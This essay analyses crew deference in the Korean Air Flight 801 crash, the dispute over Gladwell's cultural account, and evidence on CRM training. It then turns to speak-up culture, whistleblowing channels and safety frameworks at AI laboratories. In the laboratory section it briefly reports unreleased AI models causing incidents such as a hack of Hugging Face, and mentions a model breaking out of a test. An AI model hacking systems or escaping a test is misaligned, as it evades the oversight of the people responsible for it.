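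The report discusses the general difficulty junior pilots have in challenging captains, and cites an earlier study of major accidents at American airlines from 1978 to 1990. In more than 80% of them, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. Pilots commonly take turns flying, so the figure would probably be nearer half if it made no difference who monitored whom, although captains may keep the harder flights for themselves. The report discusses letting the first officer fly the approach while the captain monitors as one remedy, since captains find it easier to correct first officers than the reverse. It recommends research into this method, which would help in any country.

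The first officer's "sink rate okay" is the remark that bears most directly on deference. An alarm had sounded, and he could have repeated its warning without contradicting anybody, but he dismissed it. If he had seen the danger and been afraid to say so, he would have had no reason to offer reassurance, so he probably had not understood how low they were. He may still have deferred to the captain earlier, when he did not challenge the premature descents.

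He probably had not understood how low they were, because he would have had no reason to offer reassurance if he had seen the danger and been afraid to say so. He may still have deferred to the captain earlier, when he did not object to the premature descents.

### Gladwell's explanation

Gladwell argued in *Outliers* that the first officer and flight engineer saw trouble long before the last six seconds but only hinted at it. In his account, Korean speakers soften what they say to superiors and leave the listener to work out the meaning, which a tired captain may fail to do. He wrote that Korean Air recovered once it dealt with this cultural legacy. It hired David Greenberg from Delta Air Lines to run flight operations, and he made English, the language of aviation, a priority.

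Hofstede's index gives this argument little support. South Korea scores 60 on power distance and France 68, so if the country scores are a guide, French first officers should find it harder to challenge a captain than Korean first officers do. Gladwell had a more relevant source, a ranking of countries by their pilots' own answers, which put South Korea second, after Brazil, but that ranking cannot show what these three men were thinking.

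### The dispute over the transcript

In July 2013, after an Asiana Airlines crash in San Francisco revived Gladwell's theory, the Korean American who writes the blog Ask a Korean! published a long critique of it. Gladwell sent a reply, which the blogger posted and answered in *My Thoughts on Gladwell's Response* (2013).

The blogger's best point is that Gladwell left out eight of the eleven lines in an exchange about the rain, including the first officer's plain remark about conditions at Guam and the captain's own comment that it was raining a lot. Gladwell quoted the captain saying that he was sleepy, and then the first officer asking, "Don't you think it rains more? In this area, here?" He read the question as a veiled warning that the captain had no backup plan if he could not see the runway.

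The official timeline supports the blogger. The captain had already told the first officer to request a detour, and he repeated the instruction right after the question about the rain. The controller approved the detour within half a minute. The captain therefore took the question as a remark about the weather ahead and acted on it. The flight engineer's later comment that the weather radar had helped them, which Gladwell also read as a hint, makes sense as an ordinary remark from a crew using radar to avoid storms.

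Gladwell replied that the first officer had mentioned only the weather, and had not said that the captain was wrong or that he needed another plan quickly. This is fair, because "Guam condition is no good" does not challenge anyone's decision. However, both writers concentrated on a conversation about 20 minutes before the crash. The time to challenge the captain was in the last two minutes, when he descended below 2,000 feet too early. Hints and politeness do not explain why nobody mentioned this.

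Gladwell also overstated what the first officer could have done. He wrote that the first officer would have had enough time to clear the hill if he had seized the controls six seconds before impact. The NTSB said only that an aggressive climb at that point "might have cleared the terrain".

The two also disagreed about the airline's record. Gladwell listed seven Korean Air losses between 1978 and 1997. Soviet fighters had attacked two of those aircraft, and North Korean agents had blown up a third. Gladwell answered that the list came from the NTSB and that straying into Soviet airspace reflects on pilots' competence. His argument about competence is reasonable for the two navigation errors but doesn't apply to the bombing, and navigation errors are not evidence of deference. The blogger accepted that the airline's record was poor even without these cases.

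Language is a harder point to settle. The blogger objected that Gladwell wrote at length about Korean honorifics without mentioning that the crew spoke mostly English. Their English was evidently good, since a Continental captain who heard Flight 801 on the radio says in the NTSB's *Interview Summaries* that he thought an American was speaking. But much of any count of the crew's English consists of checklists and radio calls, which leave little room for deference in any language. The blogger was also wrong to say that only small talk was in Korean. The captain used Korean 40 seconds before impact to ask whether the glideslope was working.

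Gladwell replied that people who switch to English keep the assumptions of their own culture. If so, English lessons should do little to reduce deference, which weakens his account of the recovery. He said Greenberg's point was instead that pilots would find it easier to learn less hierarchical habits in a new language. That is possible, but he offered no evidence.

The blogger's argument about rank and age is weaker. He thought the captain would have treated the flight engineer with respect because the engineer was about 15 years older and both subordinates had graduated from the Air Force Academy. He later posted a correction after a former naval officer told him how rank works among Korean military pilots. He had also assumed that the captain outranked the others because the captain had joined the airline first, but the crew records in Misencik (1998), *Operations / Human Performance Group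 Chairman's Factual Report*, show that the engineer joined in 1979, eight years before the captain. The engineer had failed pilot training and become a navigator, so he was never in line to be a captain.

Gladwell's strongest reply was that Korean Air itself brought in the Delta team, and he asked whether the airline was wrong about its own problem. But an airline can hire foreign trainers because its training is poor, whatever it thinks about culture. At the NTSB's hearing, Korean Air's deputy director of flight operations blamed short-term and superficial management, a statement the company later tried to withdraw. The better evidence for Gladwell is in Misencik's report, where the airline's director of academic training recalls "cultural" difficulties in teaching first officers and flight engineers to intervene, which he said had since been overcome.

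Gladwell never said whether he had asked a Korean pilot to read the transcript, which would have been the obvious way to test his interpretation. The investigators' specialist, Reitan (1998), warned in *Cockpit Voice Recorder Transcript* that parts of the transcript could mislead out of context and that nobody should draw conclusions from it alone.

### What Korean Air changed

Korean Air already had a CRM course when Flight 801 crashed. Misencik reports that it bought the programme from United Air Lines and began teaching it in December 1986. The four-day course taught junior crew members to intervene and captains to encourage them to do so. Pilots had a yearly simulator session on CRM but no classroom refresher. According to the final report, the flight engineer had taken the course in 1987 and the captain in 1989, but the first officer, whose job was to challenge the captain, had never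 taken it.

By January 2000, according to the NTSB, the airline had made these changes:

- it hired outside trainers to teach decision-making, communication and CRM;
- it added a variety of approaches to its simulator sessions, including ones with the distance equipment away from the airport;
- it raised the minimum experience for captains from 3,000 flight hours and three years to 4,000 hours and five years;
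- it began recruiting pilots worldwide;
- it planned to fit all its aircraft with an improved terrain-warning system by the end of 2003.

The reform also brought in foreign training captains, more English teaching and a new head of safety. Outside pressure grew at the same time. In October 1998 the Korean government suspended 138 of the airline's domestic flights for six months and hired more safety inspectors. Delta and Air France ended their partnerships with the airline.

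In *Outliers* (2008), Gladwell called the airline's safety record since 1999 spotless. Excluding attacks, Korean Air had five fatal crashes from 1978 to 1999. At that rate, it would have about a 13% chance of going nine years without one by luck alone. Its traffic was also growing, which makes luck less likely, so the improvement was probably real.

The cause of the recovery is much less clear, because the airline changed so many things within a few years and no similar airline changed only one of them. Several of the changes could have prevented the Guam crash without making anyone less deferential. The improved terrain-warning system, which was not yet available for that model of 747, would have given a first alert about 60 seconds before impact and pull-up warnings from 45 seconds before. Practice with a beacon away from the airport might have prevented the captain's confusion. The recovery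 is also compatible with both sides of the dispute. Gladwell holds that people can change culturally learned habits, while his critics can answer that the airline recovered by training its pilots properly and that Korean culture stayed much the same.

### Evaluations of CRM training

Studies that compare people before and after CRM training, or trained people with untrained ones, are a better guide to its effects than one airline's history. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor et al., 2008) combined 16 evaluations. Participants liked the training, which had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. Few studies had measured whether organisations became safer.

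In a later meta-analysis of 20 studies in acute hospital care, Angela O'Dea, O'Connor and Ivan Keogh (2014) again found that the training had a large effect on behaviour, at 1.25 standard deviations, but this time the effect on attitudes was only 0.22. People may therefore learn to act differently without changing their minds much about authority, so training might work even where culture is hard to change. The evidence was insufficient to show that the training benefited patients or had a lasting effect.

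Accidents are too rare for a similar test in aviation. Suppose that untrained crews have one accident per million flights and training halves the rate. Researchers would need roughly 46 million flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about eight times the number of South Korean flights in Enomoto and Geisler's 43 years of data.

Deaths in surgery are common enough to study. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 American veterans' hospitals that had introduced team training based on CRM with 34 that had not yet introduced it. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. The researchers did not randomly assign hospitals to the training, and the programme included briefings, checklists and lessons in speaking up, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from staff challenging their seniors.

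## Speaking up in AI laboratories: what is borrowed from aviation and what is known

Hospitals adopted CRM training more or less whole. Writers on AI laboratories have borrowed less from aviation, mainly its way of handling safety reports. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that laboratories build a "speak-up culture", in which employees can raise concerns without fear. They compare it with aviation's "just culture", by which they mean that nobody retaliates against people who report problems. They also recommend anonymous reporting, because laboratory staff may discover a new danger by chance. They mention neither CRM nor power distance in their discussion of culture.

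In aviation, just culture mainly protects people who report honest mistakes, often their own, so that the airline can learn from them later. CRM is meant to help a first officer contradict the captain during a flight when necessary.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues come closer to CRM in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters. They cite research on team training that helps people overcome hierarchy, and they describe a culture that lets a junior pilot override a senior one. But they think the override will work only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which managers launched in the cold even though a few engineers had repeatedly warned against it.

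Some people in AI safety value CRM's lesson about timid juniors but expect most other aviation practices to transfer badly. Checklists work in aviation because people understand the tasks and the ways they go wrong, which is much less true of AI research. A laboratory that imports procedures unsuited to its work may perform them for show, and its staff may get used to ignoring them. This objection doesn't apply to CRM's basic lesson, since a junior researcher can question a senior one without a checklist.

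Discussions of speaking up in AI laboratories rarely mention power distance, and no published study appears to have measured it there. The nearest thing to such a study is *Prestige Tax*, a proposal on an online forum to measure how much people in AI safety teams hold back in front of senior colleagues.

### How a laboratory differs from a cockpit

In a cockpit, both pilots can read the same instruments, and the captain is one seat away. In a laboratory, perhaps only the few people who ran a test know that a model behaved dangerously, and they may work several levels below the executives who decide what to do about it. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have incentives to pass on good news. If bad news must go through four managers in turn, and each passes on 70% of what they receive, about a quarter of it reaches the top. Assertiveness training for junior staff would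 not prevent this loss, because the loss happens after they have spoken.

Laboratory staff usually have more time to raise a concern than a cockpit crew does. The crew of Flight 801 had about two minutes to object to the captain's descent, while an argument over whether to release a model can last for weeks. Staff can write their concern down, ask a colleague to check it and report it anonymously, so it makes sense to borrow aviation's reporting systems before its cockpit techniques. But some dangers develop quickly. Campos and colleagues point out that an aircraft's safety risks emerge once it starts flying, whereas an AI model can be dangerous while it is still in training. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI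 models. CRM would be more useful when someone notices a model breaking out of a test and may have only minutes to persuade a colleague to stop it.

A first officer who stays silent may die in a crash, whereas a laboratory employee usually runs no more risk than the rest of the public by staying silent and may lose a job and valuable shares by speaking up. According to The Information, OpenAI drew criticism in May 2024 for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, a policy it has since dropped. Pilots do not always insist even when they fear for their lives, so concern for the public may not be enough to make laboratory staff insist.

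Pilots also agree that flying into a hill is a disaster, whereas laboratory staff who know the same facts disagree about how serious the danger is. Some of the insiders in Mills's report think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. Kroll and colleagues, who want AI developers to take safety culture more seriously, reject worries about hypothetical future systems altogether. An executive who carries on after a warning may therefore have listened well and disagreed, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether the executive's reasons are good or just an excuse.

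Aviation avoids many such arguments by setting limits in advance, such as the 2,000 feet on the chart for Guam. AI companies' nearest equivalent is the safety framework, a published policy on how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A junior employee at these companies cannot simply point to a number and say the project has passed it.

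Many airlines require the pilot flying to abandon a landing if either pilot calls for it. Brookings' *Researchers united* says that perhaps no employee of an AI company can stop a release alone, since its leaders control the budget. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that assesses dangerous capabilities, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company's leaders can make decisions without it and that the board can reverse those decisions. Kroll and colleagues think a warning is most likely to change the outcome if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. Anthropic had gone some way towards this by committing to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, but it removed that commitment in version 3 of its framework and published a long explanation.

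After a crash, independent investigators can recover the cockpit recording and publish a transcript. Laboratories have no equivalent routine. Kroll and colleagues observe that software tools automatically keep a history of every version of the code, but that developers record their decisions about goals and requirements haphazardly, if at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine whether a laboratory has a culture of actively looking for hidden problems, as well as the right policies. Auditors with access to internal messages could also score warnings and responses, as Noort and colleagues did with cockpit transcripts. They could include projects that turned out well, which would avoid the main weakness of crash data.

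### Whether staff speak up

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

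This is evidence that people keep quiet about their concerns, but the headline overstates it. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. "AI workers" is also a far larger group than the staff of AI laboratories. The figure is not clearly unusual, either. *Prestige Tax* cites a 2003 study in which 85% of employees had withheld important information from their supervisors for fear of social consequences.

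Another survey, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), covered about 120 software practitioners who had seen ethical issues in their products. Only 19% said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues. But just 61% felt that their opinions on such issues were valued, and 25% said they could rarely or never intervene. The survey was not specific to AI laboratories, but it suggests that getting people to speak up may be easier than making sure they are heard.

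Better evidence may come from an anonymous survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI, a nonprofit founded in Berlin as the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is running it with Coventry University. The survey asks both about barriers to speaking up and about how companies evaluate the concerns employees raise. AIWI will not compare or rank the companies, which may encourage honest answers but means the survey will not show how laboratories differ.

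Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter on 28 July 2026. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatories and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It shows that many laboratory staff are willing to speak up, but not that junior staff can contradict their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with the head of their company.

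Rank can also affect whether a company listens to its employees. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes elite researchers who criticise their employers openly. Competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and they have unusual influence over company policy. As an example, the article cites the decision by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to abandon plans for a further $25 million, which it discusses as a matter of political strategy. If the researchers did bring about that decision, the company listened to people it badly needed to keep. A new employee with unvested shares is in a much weaker position.

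### Channels for raising concerns

In July 2025, Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German organisation that supports whistleblowers, complained that no leading AI company had published its whistleblowing policy, and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. AIWI counted OpenAI as an exception and reported that many AI employees do not know their company's policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken further steps, according to The Information, though both had also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. An unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get these policies published.

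Stelling and colleagues rated the commitments to a speak-up culture in the twelve safety frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%, while most of the others got 10% or less. Anthropic earned its score with three promises:

- staff can anonymously report breaches of the framework to the executive responsible for it;
- reports about that executive can go to the board;
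- the company will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but does not promise protection from retaliation.

These ratings only measure channels. Stelling and colleagues stress that companies may not follow their written frameworks, and that a company with a thin framework may have better practices than its documents suggest. One rated commitment, in Nvidia's framework, is to interview engineering teams to learn about early warning signs, which does not depend on an engineer deciding to complain. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a safety index for AI companies, includes a more demanding criterion for channels, which is whether the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers on their own initiative and bring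 in outside experts without approval.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this compulsory. State law already protected employees who reported legal violations, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). But an AI model can be dangerous without breaking any law, so SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's actions. This duty to respond is modest, since the company may still decide to do nothing. Employees in other jobs may also discover dangers, but they do not get this extra protection.

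### What happens to warnings

AIWI has collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns. It found that in most of them, people first raised the concern inside the company and usually went outside only after that failed. The pattern is similar in other industries. *Call on AI companies*, written for AIWI's publication campaign, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that three quarters of the recipients of its whistleblower awards had tried internal routes first.

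These cases show that some insiders speak up and are not properly listened to, but not how often this happens. Like crash recordings, they tend to leave out warnings that worked, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to contact a journalist. The campaigners concede in *Call on AI companies* that some internal systems may be working relatively well, and that neither they nor the insiders know whether this is so.

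Resignations are just as hard to interpret. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic left their jobs within days of each other in February 2026 and warned publicly about the risks. They spoke up, but their leaving does not by itself show whether anyone had listened to them before. One commenter on the forum post *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* thinks that people concerned with existential risks, such as human extinction, have left OpenAI mostly because they felt sidelined or unhappy. That would be a failure to listen rather than retaliation, so rules against retaliation would not prevent it.

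Mills's November 2026 report has the most recent evidence on listening, and that evidence is mixed. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit first. But OpenAI told her it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. The report does not establish that the companies took these steps because employees had warned them.

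### Comparisons between countries

Hofstede's scores are a weak basis for predicting how laboratories will behave. China scores 80 on the PDI, the United States 40 and Britain 35, which would suggest that Chinese researchers find it hardest to challenge their superiors. But China's score is especially weak because mainland China was not among the countries in Hofstede's IBM data and its score is a later estimate. A score of 80 also does not mean twice as much deference as a score of 40. *Culture and International Usability Testing*, which applies the index to interviews with software users, treats a country's rank as important but the size of its score as usually unimportant.

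The larger problem is the ecological fallacy of inferring individuals' traits from data about groups. *What You Use is What You Get* (2024), a critique of the use of Hofstede's model in research on software teams, notes that it describes nations. The model fits AI laboratories especially poorly because they recruit internationally. One Anthropic employee signed *Pacing the Frontier* "as a foreign national", and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

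The PDI does not predict the ratings of safety frameworks well either. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, yet Anthropic scored 90% for speak-up commitments and OpenAI scored 25%. G42 also scored 90%, although the United Arab Emirates shares the Arab countries' high PDI of 80. Google DeepMind was not among the four companies with high scores, although it is based in Britain, which has a low PDI of 35. Written commitments may be a poor guide to behaviour, and companies in hierarchical countries might write more rules because informal challenge is harder there.

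Comparing safety practice directly between countries would require answers to the same questions, or the same kind of records, from laboratories in each country. The main sources on AI laboratories do not provide these. None of the twelve companies in the ratings is Chinese, although the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai agreed in 2024 to publish a framework. AIWI's survey covers only American companies and Google DeepMind, and most of the reporting on staff concerns is about OpenAI and Anthropic.

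*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of recent studies, cites one in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would reduce income gaps between regions. German participants in another study emphasised equity and privacy. These findings do not show whether practitioners in different countries would raise their concerns with their managers, or how the managers would respond.

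### Whether "culture" explains anything

Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014) argue in *Setting culture apart* that safety researchers often use culture to explain behaviour that their definition of culture already includes. These researchers define culture as "the way we do things around here", so it cannot also explain why people do those things. The usual idea of safety culture is open to the same objection, since it covers an organisation's habits of reporting danger. If the evidence for a laboratory's poor safety culture is that its staff do not report dangers, then citing that culture as the cause of their silence only renames the silence.

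Myers and colleagues also object that talk of culture draws attention away from power. Hospitals teach junior surgeons to question senior ones, but the juniors still need letters of recommendation from them. At an AI laboratory, the manager who hears a concern may also influence the employee's promotion. Training would not change that. Myers and colleagues call it naive to assume that better communication will change relations of power. This probably takes the point too far, because the hospital studies of CRM suggest that training can be useful without changing those relations.

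Workplace culture and structural barriers are easily confused, as coverage of a recent study of AI engineers shows. The headline of the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* cites "workplace culture" as what prevents engineers from acting on those risks, but the study's own title refers to "structural barriers". A company can remove a structural barrier, such as a rule that ties equity to silence, without first changing what anybody believes.

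The term is worth keeping if it refers to shared beliefs about how things are and ought to be done, roughly as Myers and colleagues recommend. Kroll and colleagues similarly describe culture as something that makes certain actions seem possible and legitimate but does not carry them out. If two laboratories had the same anonymous channel, the same rules on equity and similar hazards, but staff at one used the channel ten times as often, the rules could not explain the difference. Beliefs about what happens to people who report might explain it. Researchers could test this by asking staff at both laboratories what they expect to happen if they raise a concern, before counting the reports and the responses.
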